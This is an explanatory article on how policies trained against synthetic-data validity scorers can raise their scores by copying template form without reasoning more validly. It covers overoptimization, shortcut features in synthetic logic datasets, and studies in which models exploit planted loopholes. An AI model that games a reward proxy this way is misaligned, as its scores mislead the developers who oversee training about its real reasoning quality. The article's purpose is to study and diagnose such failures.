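# Optimization pressure against validity scorers trained on synthetic data

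## What is a validity scorer, and how does it train a model?

A validity scorer is a machine-learning model that scores how well an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Some scorers rate the argument as a whole, and others rate each step. Developers of language models use the scores to choose among several answers from a model, or to train the model by rewarding high-scoring answers. The language model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a numerical reward.

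The best-known reward models predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Validity is a narrower target with a precise definition, so a computer program can write thousands of training arguments and label each one correctly. These arguments (synthetic validity data) tend to reuse sentence patterns, number their premises and put "therefore" before the last line. This template form has no bearing on whether a conclusion follows, but a scorer may still come to rely on it. A policy that trains against the scorer may then get better at reasoning, or only at imitating the program's arguments.

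### Validity, soundness and monotonicity

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. The premises can be absurd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device, so every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. It is unsound because a sound argument must also have true premises.

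The same article gives a second argument: all popes live in the Vatican; John Paul II lived in the Vatican; therefore John Paul II was a pope. It reads smoothly, and its premises and conclusion are all true, but it is invalid because Swiss Guards live in the Vatican too. The flaw is easier to see in another argument of the same form: basketballs are round; the Earth is round; therefore the Earth is a basketball. Most logicians hold that validity depends only on form, which is what remains when letters replace the content words. The form here is "all A are F; X is F; therefore X is an A", which is invalid whatever the letters stand for.

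A good validity scorer should therefore rate the toaster argument above the pope argument. Language models without special training tend to do the reverse. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on judging syllogisms in twelve languages. It starts from the premise that language models overrate the validity of arguments that agree with real-world knowledge.

Machine-learning papers sometimes use the word "soundness" differently. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) defines it as the share of examples in which the final answer is correct and the reasoning path is valid. This measure does not require the premises to be true of the world.

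Classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, is also monotonic: if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows after one adds more. In symbols, if Σ ⊨ φ then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊨ φ, where Σ and Σ′ are sets of premises, φ is the conclusion and ⊨ means "entails". This holds because an argument is invalid only if some possible situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. An extra premise can rule out situations but cannot add any, so it never creates a counterexample. Everyday inference is not monotonic. *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bird named Tweety. People who hear that Tweety is a bird infer that Tweety flies, but withdraw the inference when they learn that Tweety is a penguin. Soundness is not monotonic either, since adding a false premise makes a sound argument unsound.

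### Who supplies the premises

In the closed setting, the problem states the premises and the policy has to work from them. Logic puzzles are closed, as are most of the tasks on which researchers have built validity scorers. Two examples are FoVer (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*) and MuseD (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals in RLHF*). In the open setting, the policy writes its own premises, as it must when a user asks for an argument about whether a city should cap rents.

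Monotonicity has little effect in the closed setting, because a checker can reject any step that relies on something the problem did not state. In the open setting, the policy can make any invalid argument valid by adding premises, and adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. For example, adding "everyone who lives in the Vatican is a pope" makes the argument about John Paul II valid. The new premise is false, so the argument is still unsound, but that is no basis for a lower score if the scorer rates only validity. Some premises work for any argument, such as "if all of the above is true, then so is the conclusion".

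### Why builders turn to synthetic data

A validity scorer can be trained on people's judgments of which arguments are valid, but people disagree, sometimes reasonably. For example, "Juan is a bachelor, therefore he is not married" has the surface form "x is F, therefore x is not G", which is invalid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some logicians make the argument valid by adding an unstated premise that bachelors are unmarried, and others by replacing "bachelor" with its definition. Ambiguity can also affect whether an argument is valid. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" can mean that the couple are paying a visit to dignitaries or that they are dignitaries on a visit, and a conclusion can follow from one reading but not the other.

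People also accept some inferences in conversation that are not formally valid. For example, most people who are told they will get ten dollars if they mow the lawn conclude that they will get nothing if they do not, which is sensible but formally invalid. The dataset in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) has separate labels for everyday acceptability and formal validity on each of its 200 inferences. An annotator who does not know the difference could easily give one judgment when asked for the other.

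Labelling every step of a long solution is also slow, and annotators may disagree. Kamoi and colleagues note that 30% of the annotated solutions for ProcessBench, a test set of step-by-step mathematics, were discarded because agreement was too low. A common automatic substitute is to have a language model continue from a given step many times and count how often it reaches the right final answer. This takes a lot of computation, and it measures the step's chance of leading to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), treats these as separate kinds of label and calls the first a step's "value". The two can differ because a model can go wrong after a valid step or recover from an invalid one.

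A solver avoids both difficulties. Kamoi and colleagues give an example in which the premises are "if A then B", "if B then C", and A, and the task is to show C. Suppose a model's first step infers B from "if A then B" and A. The solver searches for an assignment of true and false that satisfies those two premises and the denial of B. None exists, so the step is valid. Suppose the second step infers C from B and "if A then B". This time the search succeeds, with B true and C false, so the step gets the label "incorrect". C does follow from the original premises, but the model cited the wrong rule, and a human reader who knew the answer might well have missed the error.

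Other builders make the errors themselves. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a proof that a symbolic prover has checked, corrupt one step, and recompute everything after it so that it stays consistent with the mistake. For most error types, the prover then confirms that the corrupted step does not follow from the earlier ones. They translate both versions into English with the same background and names, so the two differ mainly in their reasoning. The first error in the corrupted version is therefore known at no annotation cost. They acknowledge, though, that the errors come from predefined templates and may not cover the mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning.

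The labels are exact for a formal object, but the scorer's input is text. Exact labels don't guarantee that the scorer will use the features of the text that make those labels correct.

### From a score to training pressure

A scorer can be an outcome reward model, which gives one score to a complete answer, or a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step based on the problem and the steps before it. Getting a single score from a PRM requires a rule for combining the step scores. Kamoi and colleagues use the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. There are three common ways to use these whole-answer scores.

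The simplest method is best-of-n. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, the scorer rates them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the policy's weights, although developers can go on to fine-tune it on the winners. Selection alone still shifts the distribution of answers that users see. Researchers usually measure this shift with KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. Choosing among 7 answers gives a KL divergence of about 1.1, and choosing among 60,000 gives about 10. Selection on this scale stays close to the original policy, and even a very large n shifts the distribution only modestly further.

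A scorer's judgments can train a model through preference pairs. In the recipe of *RS-DPO* (2024), the policy writes k answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Any two answers whose scores differ by more than a threshold become a pair, with the higher-scoring answer preferred and the other rejected. The best-known method for training on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced as a replacement for reinforcement learning. For each pair, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities that the starting model gave them. The pairs don't include the reason for the preference, so if the preferred answers are more often valid and also more often have numbered premises, training pushes the policy toward both.

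In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the scorer rates them, the ratings are used to update the policy's weights, and the updated policy writes the next batch. A widely used version is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of an answer with a positive advantage more likely and those of an answer with a negative advantage less likely, usually with a penalty on KL divergence to keep the policy near its starting point. Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Their advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. If they instead score 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68, the advantages are the same. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*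 (2025) notes this bias toward prompts whose answers vary little in score. It could matter a good deal for a validity scorer. If all four answers are equally valid and the top one scores 0.02 above the mean only because of a well-placed "therefore", training still pushes the policy toward "therefore" as strongly as if the gap were 0.2.

All three methods use the score as a proxy for something else, and the proxy can fail under enough optimization pressure. Overoptimization means raising a proxy score so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. Gao and colleagues were the first to measure it carefully. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a large reward model's labels as the ground truth, trained smaller reward models on them, and then optimized against the smaller models with both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The "true" score, given by the large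 model, rose at first and later declined, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

How much optimization pressure a scorer can withstand depends partly on how much data it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified model in which the policy selects among responses with normally distributed quality. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the spread in true quality, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), moving the policy further cannot raise this bound and risks overoptimization.

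A synthetic data generator can easily make M very large, but in this formula the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of M, so ten times the data adds only about 2.3 to it. The budget also depends on p, which represents how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. If generated syllogisms have little in common with what a policy writes about rent caps, a million of them may help far less than we would expect from their number. This last point is an inference from the model, which Aouad and colleagues tested on general prompts, not on logic.

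### What a higher score can mean

Suppose a policy's average validity score rises from 0.60 to 0.80 during training. The policy may now draw fewer conclusions that do not follow. Or the same share of its arguments may be valid as before, but with premise lists, numbered steps and formal connectives added. Both the reasoning and the presentation may also have changed. The average is 0.80 in each case, so we cannot determine from the score alone which of these happened.

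Telling them apart requires a measure of validity that is independent of the scorer, and a separate measure of template form. Researchers can then ask whether validity rose at all, and how much of the gain in score would remain if the form of the arguments had stayed the same. In the closed setting, a solver can measure validity, provided that someone can translate the policy's prose into formal statements. In the open setting, there is no fixed list of premises to check against, so measuring validity still requires the human judgments that synthetic data was meant to replace.

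A change of form also doesn't prove that the model is only imitating the templates, because writing out the premises may help it keep track of them and so reason better. The change is worrying if the model adopts the template form without its reasoning becoming more valid.

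## What can a scorer learn from synthetic proofs besides validity?

A policy can gain score from template form only if the scorer has learned from its training data to respond to that form. Researchers have trained both classifiers and solvers on synthetic logic. A classifier reads premises and a conclusion and outputs a label such as "true" or "false", so it is effectively a validity scorer. A solver writes its own proof or answer. Experiments with solvers can show that synthetic logic teaches reasoning, but a good solver does not guarantee a good scorer, so it matters which kind of model each result is about.

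### How a program writes logic problems

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) described RuleTaker, the generator that most later work builds on or reacts to. RuleTaker starts with a random "theory" of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in a formal language. One theory contains the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green. A reasoning program applies the rules until nothing new follows and records each conclusion with its proof. A conclusion's depth is the number of steps needed to derive it, so "Bob is rough" has depth 1 and "Bob is green" has depth 2.

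A classifier trained on too narrow a range of proof depths can learn a rule that fails at other depths. Clark and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to label statements as true or false. They trained one version only on depth-0 questions, which need no inference because the theory either states the fact or does not. It learned to label every unstated fact as false, which is always correct on that data. It scored 11.2% on questions that needed five inference steps, far below chance, because most of those questions were about facts that the rules prove.

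The program also needs false statements. If it made them only by negating derived facts, a scorer could predict the label from the word "not". RuleTaker negates some derived facts and also adds an equal number of statements about facts that the rules do not prove. Half of the added statements are plain and labeled "false", and half are negated and labeled "true". In theories that contain no negation, "not" is then equally common in true and false statements.

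This fix creates a problem for anyone who wants a validity scorer. Under what logicians call the closed-world assumption, "Dave is not blue" is labelled "true" merely because nothing proves that Dave is blue. The premises leave Dave's colour open, so the conclusion does not follow in the classical sense, and a new fact about Dave could reverse the label. A scorer trained on these labels would learn to accept some invalid arguments. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) introduced a version of the data with a third label, "unknown", for statements that the premises neither prove nor refute. It also repaired the original data, where a bug had let through a few theories whose facts could have more than one valid set of truth values. Synthetic data therefore gives exact validity labels only if the generator works correctly and counts a conclusion as true only when it follows from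 the premises.

Balancing the labels feature by feature can still leave gaps in the training data. Clark and colleagues tested their classifiers on hand-written rules about electrical circuits, such as a rule that a bell rings if current runs through its circuit. On the most complicated set of rules, the classifier trained on proofs of up to five steps scored 76.7%, while one trained on proofs of at most one step scored 97.5%. Almost all the failures involved a rule whose conditions did not hold, particularly when the conditions were about one thing, such as a circuit, and the conclusion was about another, such as a bell. RuleTaker very rarely generates such cases.

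Finally, the program turns the formulas into English. RuleTaker has three sentence patterns for rules, including "If someone is X then they are Y" and "All X people are Y", and picks among them at random. True and false examples use the same patterns, so a scorer can't use the pattern to predict the label within the dataset. But a scorer trained on this data never sees text in any other form. Clark and colleagues had crowdworkers rewrite facts and rules in their own words, for example "A kind person will certainly be young". The best classifier scored 99.2% on templated problems and 66.6% on rewritten ones.

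At a depth of four steps, the same classifier scored 99.2% on templated problems and 25.4% on rewritten ones. The depth-0 classifier, which treats unstated facts as false, scored only 4.2% on those rewritten questions, so nearly all of them must concern facts that the rules prove. The best classifier therefore treated roughly three-quarters of these provable facts as unproved once the premises were in ordinary prose. Used as a reward, it would have heavily favoured template wording, although wording had no influence on any label in its training data. A classifier that also trained on rewritten examples scored 98.8%, so the fault is easy to repair for rewordings of this kind.

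RuleTaker's rules all have the same logical shape, from conditions to a conclusion. *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (Morishita, Morio and colleagues, 2023) introduces a more general generator, FLD, which uses a small set of basic inference rules that can together derive every valid inference in first-order logic. FLD builds the proof first, joining randomly chosen steps into a tree with the premises at the leaves and the conclusion at the root. It then adds distractors, irrelevant facts that resemble the real premises in form, and fills in random content. A premise might read "If an earthquake occurs, then the year ends", so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

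FLD makes a "disproved" example by negating the conclusion, and an "unknown" one by dropping some of the premises that the proof needs. Both edits could leave traces. An example with missing premises is shorter unless extra distractors make up the difference, and a negated conclusion may be more likely to contain "not". These traces are inferred from the procedure, not measured, but they are the first things to check in any dataset whose negatives come from editing positives.

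The choice of distractors also affects what a scorer can learn. *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus* (Morishita et al., 2024) reports that, in preliminary experiments, models that had seen many proofs concluding H from "F and G" and "if F and G, then H" often still concluded H when G was missing. Earlier generators used random formulas as distractors, which seldom come this close to a valid inference. A classifier could reject most of them by checking whether the right words are present. The 2024 dataset, FLD×2, deliberately includes distractors that almost permit a valid inference. It also uses a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and about 50 inference rules, compared with at most 100 words and 2 rules in RuleTaker.

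Skill at solving one generator's problems can fail to transfer to another's. In 2023 experiments, Morishita and colleagues trained solvers on one dataset, gave them 300 examples from another and tested them on the second. A solver trained on RuleTaker wrote correct proofs for 92.4% of RuleTaker problems but only 54.5% of problems from a version of FLD with similar proof depths. A solver that had seen only the 300 FLD examples did about as well (54.7%). Differences in wording mattered much less. After 300 examples of problems rewritten by crowdworkers, the RuleTaker solver reached 91.3% on that dataset.

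### Near-perfect accuracy without reasoning

These gaps could simply reflect new vocabulary, new inference rules or new sentence patterns. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ruled out all three explanations and still found a failure. They used a deliberately small problem space called SimpleLogic. Each problem uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150 and contains facts such as "Alice is smart", rules such as "If smart and cautious, then sad", and a query about one adjective. Problems have at most four rules per adjective, each with one to three conditions, and no negation. The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and no problem needs more than six steps.

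They trained BERT, a pretrained model from 2018, as a true-or-false classifier. To rule out a lack of capacity, they first set BERT's weights by hand so that the first layer parses the text and each later layer applies the rules once. This version answered every problem correctly, so weights that solve the task exist, and the question is whether training finds them.

Zhang and colleagues generated training problems in two ways. In rule-priority sampling, they picked the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules at random, chose the facts and rules, and then computed the labels. In label-priority sampling, they made each adjective true or false at random and then chose facts and rules that agreed with those labels. Either method can produce any problem in SimpleLogic. Each dataset had 560,000 examples, with 80,000 at each depth from zero to six. The table gives accuracy in percent.

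| Training data | Test data | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Modified label-priority | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

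Each classifier did very well on the kind of data it was trained on and badly on the other kind, at least for longer proofs. Training on both kinds seemed to solve the problem, but when Zhang and colleagues changed label-priority sampling slightly, so that problems had more alternative proofs on average, accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2%. The rules of logic are the same however the problems are sampled, so a classifier that had learned them would score about the same in every row of the table.

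### Statistical features

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to what they call statistical features, which are summaries of a problem that correlate strongly with its label. The simplest is the number of rules. In the rule-priority data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are labeled true, compared with 92.7% of problems with 80 rules, so a classifier can do well on the 80-rule problems without reading the rules.

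The correlation comes from monotonicity, because if the adjectives and facts stay fixed, adding rules can increase but never reduce the number of adjectives that follow. Zhang and colleagues found the pattern under both sampling methods and under uniform sampling, and they expect it in any dataset not built specifically to avoid it, so careless design of the generator is not to blame. A reward that depends on this correlation is awkward because a policy that writes its own premises also decides how many to write.

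The number of facts works the same way. A less obvious feature is what they call the branching factor, the average number of adjectives per rule when each fact counts as a rule with one adjective. With F facts and R rules containing L adjectives in total, it equals (F + L)/(F + R). Rules with more conditions apply less often, so a high branching factor makes "true" less likely.

To test whether BERT relied on the correlation between rule count and label, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-priority data, with equal numbers of true and false problems at each rule count up to 80. They kept the dataset size and the distribution of rule counts the same. At six steps, the classifier trained on the original data scored 95.5% on original problems but 88.3% on balanced ones, while the classifier trained on balanced data scored 97.0% on original problems. The balanced problems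 are also rule-priority problems, so reliance on rule count probably explains the drop. Balanced training also raised six-step accuracy on label-priority problems from 57.3% to 68.1%, but most of the errors remained, so rule count was only one of the features BERT relied on.

Balancing several features at once quickly increases the number of problems a generator must produce. Suppose a fraction p of the problems with some feature value are true, where p is more than one half. To keep a set that is half false, the generator must produce about k = 0.5/(1 − p) times as many problems as it keeps. Among problems with 15 facts, p is 0.908 and k is about 5.5. Among those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, p is 0.975 and k is 20. If they must also have exactly 58 rules, p is 0.991 and k is 55.6. These are lower bounds, because other combinations may be more lopsided. Features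 can combine in endless ways, and some may be too complicated for anyone to name. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is infeasible to remove them all.

The argument is convincing for generators that sample at random and discard the surplus. It is less convincing for generators that build valid and invalid examples in matched pairs, as Chi and Wang do when they corrupt one step of a checked proof. Both examples in a pair start from the same premises, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by rule count or any other property of the premises. It could still learn to recognise the corruption, especially if it comes from a short list of templates.

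### Proof length and matched examples

Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann (2022), in *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?*, tested both random sampling and something close to matched pairs. Their classifiers predicted whether all the sentences in a set of 15 to 30, such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist", could be true together. Validity can be tested the same way, because an argument is valid when its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true together. The theorem prover Vampire supplied the labels and a proof for each contradictory set. The sentences came from five fragments of English, some limited to nouns and others with verbs or relative clauses.

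On new random problems whose nouns and verbs were not in the training data, three pretrained models averaged between 74% and 94%, depending on the fragment. But most random contradictions are easy to find. Schlegel and colleagues sorted contradictions by the length of Vampire's proof. Averaged over the five fragments, classifiers trained on the usual mix recognised about 93% of contradictions with proofs of at most 12 lines, and 68% of those with proofs of at least 42 lines. Hard problems can be written in languages this simple. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) makes hard RuleTaker theories by translating random instances of 3SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science.

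Training on harder problems reversed the pattern. Classifiers trained only on contradictions with proofs of at least 22 lines recognised about 92% of the longest cases but only 59% of the short ones (33% in one fragment). Someone who can find a contradiction that takes 42 lines to prove should have no trouble with one that takes 12, so the classifiers had apparently learned what contradictions of a certain length tend to look like.

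For two fragments, Schlegel and colleagues then designed the examples to leave few superficial differences between contradictory and consistent sets. Their program built each contradictory set around a chain of sentences and each consistent set around a similar chain with one link reversed, then filled up both with random sentences. On the simpler fragment, RoBERTa trained on chains of two to six links and scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten. It scored 54% on random problems from the same fragment, even though the chains covered every way in which such a set can be contradictory. The other two models failed to learn the chains at all.

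Matching removes the shortcuts a classifier could have used, but the classifier may still learn something that works only on the matched examples. More variety in the training examples may help. A RoBERTa classifier trained on designed examples from both fragments scored 88% on random problems from the more complex fragment, compared with 48% for classifiers trained only on designed examples from that fragment.

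### Do these results hold for larger models?

BERT and RoBERTa are much smaller than the models that developers now train as scorers. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their result extends naturally to other neural models, but they experimented only with BERT. Rule count predicts the label in their data regardless of the model, but training may not lead a model to rely on it, especially if the model already reasons well. Prior knowledge helped RoBERTa. When Clark and colleagues consistently replaced every word in a RuleTaker dataset with a random one, which destroyed the grammar but kept the logic, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 83.3%.

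More recent work is more encouraging, though it concerns solvers. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small networks from scratch to find truth values that make a formula true. They first had to correct a shortcut in an existing dataset, whose formulas were mostly longer on the right. Networks trained on the original dataset lost at least 25% in accuracy on mirror-image formulas, even though "a and b" means the same as "b and a". The researchers then removed one combination of symbols at a time from the training data, usually by rewriting formulas into equivalent ones, and tested whether the networks could handle the missing combination.

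In most cases, the networks could handle combinations missing from their training data. Transformers that had never seen "not" applied to the variable b, for example, did almost as well on it as transformers that had. But they failed when the missing combination was "not" applied to a whole "and", "or" or "exclusive or" expression. Without training examples of "not (a or b)", none of the four architectures solved even that formula, and one transformer answered that a is true and b is false. The transformers had in effect learned a separate "not" for each operator. The same weakness would be serious in a scorer, because overlooking a "not" can turn a contradiction into an apparent proof. But these networks had fewer than two million parameters and no pretraining, so the finding may not apply to large language models.

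For large models, the 2024 experiments by Morishita and colleagues are more relevant. They trained models of up to 70 billion parameters to write proofs for FLD×2 problems and tested them on 31 benchmarks. LLaMA-3.1-70B gained up to 30 points on logic benchmarks and up to 10 on mathematics and coding. FLD×2 also produced larger gains than RuleTaker and other synthetic datasets. Learning to rely on rule count in FLD×2 could hardly explain better results on coding problems, so the models seem to have learned something more general than patterns specific to the generator.

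Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, found similar transfer with reinforcement learning. They trained on templated puzzles about fictional people, such as who is the nephew of the friend of a birdwatcher, and on generated arithmetic and logic problems. They then tested on real questions that require combining facts from several passages. Training on the puzzles about fictional people alone raised Qwen3-0.6B's F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 56% to 131% from its starting point. As training went on, the model's reasoning on real questions also contained more of the correct intermediate answers.

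Kabra and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from formatting by rewarding models only for putting an answer between the required tags, whether or not it was correct. On HotpotQA, a set of two-step questions based on Wikipedia, Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 0.02 to 0.43. Much of the second model's apparent improvement in reasoning came from following the answer format.

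They also compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the generator's worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Supervised training raised Qwen3-1.7B from 14% to 77% on new generated problems but lowered its HotpotQA score from 0.59 to 0.58. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the HotpotQA score to 0.67. For Qwen3-0.6B, supervised training raised the HotpotQA score from 0.36 to 0.40, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.48.

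This evidence supports using synthetic logic to train a policy more strongly than using it to train a scorer. The experiments rewarded final answers that matched a known correct answer, so there was no learned scorer whose errors a model could exploit. A validity scorer usually learns by supervised training on the generator's text. This is closer to the method that transferred poorly, although a scorer predicts a label instead of copying out a solution.

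A correct label is also weak evidence that the model could find the proof. Tafjord and colleagues trained a model on problems of up to three steps to write an answer and a proof together. On five-step problems with the "unknown" label available, it gave the right answer 98.9% of the time and a correct proof 24.4% of the time. With a scorer that outputs only a number, we would see the high answer accuracy but not the low proof accuracy.

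Kamoi and colleagues report that their FoVer scorers carry over from formal problems to informal text, which is more direct evidence than any result from solvers. But none of the large-model studies discussed here repeated Zhang and colleagues' basic test by training a large model as a classifier on rule-priority problems and testing it on label-priority ones.

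## When does reward pressure favour form over validity?

Training against a scorer that rewards template form can still improve a policy's reasoning if the scorer also rewards validity. The outcome depends on how much form and validity each add to the score, and on how often the policy already writes valid or template-like answers. A small example with exact arithmetic shows both effects.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

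In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the policy gains from a higher score and pays for moving away from its starting point. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the starting policy's probability of writing answer y, π(y) the trained policy's probability, and r(y) the score. Training tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)).

The first sum is the average score, the second is the KL divergence, and the positive number β sets the size of the penalty. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that DPO and several other methods are built on the same objective.

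*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Rearranging gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the same for every answer and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's new probability is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(score/β). If one answer scores Δ more than another, its odds against the other grow by a factor of exp(Δ/β), whether the extra score came from validity or from a list of numbered premises. Answers with equal scores keep their old odds.

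A smaller β means more pressure. Pressure also builds up if developers periodically reset π₀ to the latest policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that k rounds of training with these resets have the same optimum as a single round with β/k. In the paper's experiments, though, the resets gave a higher true reward than a smaller β did.

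### Four kinds of answer

Suppose, for illustration, that a scorer gives template answers 0.9 if they are valid and 0.7 if they are invalid, and gives plain prose answers 0.5 if they are valid and 0.1 if they are invalid. Validity adds 0.2 to the score of a template answer and 0.4 to that of a plain one. The scorer's only ranking mistake is to put invalid template answers above valid plain ones. The table shows the best policy at β = 0.2 for an easy problem, which the starting policy gets right 40% of the time, and for a hard one, which it gets right 1% of the time.

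| Kind of answer | Score | exp(score/β) | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, template | 0.9 | 90.0 | 10% | 53.6% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Valid, plain | 0.5 | 12.2 | 30% | 21.8% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Invalid, template | 0.7 | 33.1 | 10% | 19.7% | 19% | 80.6% |
| Invalid, plain | 0.1 | 1.6 | 50% | 4.9% | 80% | 16.9% |
| All valid | | | 40% | 75.4% | 1% | 2.6% |
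| All template | | | 20% | 73.3% | 19.1% | 81.7% |

On the easy problem, the policy's outputs become much more valid and much more template-like. On the hard problem, they adopt the template but remain almost always wrong. The average score rises by nearly the same amount, from 0.36 to 0.73 on the easy problem and from 0.22 to 0.60 on the hard one, so a developer who watched only the score would see two equally successful training runs.

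The scorer and the penalty are the same for both problems, but the policy rarely writes a valid answer to the hard problem, while it can easily write an invalid one with numbered steps. Reward pressure favours whatever the policy can readily do to raise the score.

In principle, more pressure would solve the hard problem, because valid template answers have the highest score. At β = 0.02, the formula gives 99% valid answers. But a policy learns only from answers it writes, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers to the hard problem would include a valid template answer. It would mostly learn from the other groups that template answers score higher than plain ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) proves the extreme case for a simplified model of GRPO: if the policy starts with no chance of writing a correct answer, training never gives it one.

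There is some evidence that real models also turn to shortcuts when problems get harder. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with planted loopholes such as access to the hidden solution. For most models and games, the models exploited the loopholes more often at harder levels. The experiment measured how models behave in use, not what they learn in training, so it supports the example only indirectly.

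The example also shows why a scorer's accuracy before training can mislead. Selection error is the probability that a scorer rates the worse of two answers higher when their true quality differs. For one valid and one invalid answer to the hard problem, both drawn from the starting policy, the selection error is 17%. After training it is 45%, close to chance. The scorer has not changed, but the policy now writes far more of the answers that the scorer rates incorrectly.

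### Random errors and repeated errors

An imperfect scorer doesn't always push a policy toward form. Rad and colleagues study verifiers that accept or reject each answer and make mistakes at random. They summarize each verifier by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of incorrect answers it accepts. In their model, training drives out incorrect answers whenever J is above zero, and the verifier's mistakes only slow this process. When they trained Qwen-2.5-3B to write Python code and corrupted the rewards at random, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

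This result assumes that every incorrect answer has the same chance of being accepted. A scorer that responds to template form violates this assumption because its mistakes are concentrated in a recognizable group of answers, which the policy can learn to write more often.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, using a verifier that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each problem. To test how much repetition matters, they varied the accepted wrong answer from problem to problem in some runs and used the same one for all 64 in others, which kept the verifier's error rate identical. Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When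 the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16.0% and accuracy at 84.0%.

The 16.0% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and the median run ended slightly below its starting point. At three times the learning rate, however, the share of wrong answers rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average. The effect of repetition disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. When problems share parameters, a verifier that accepts a wrong answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others too, and a verifier that rejects it makes it less likely.

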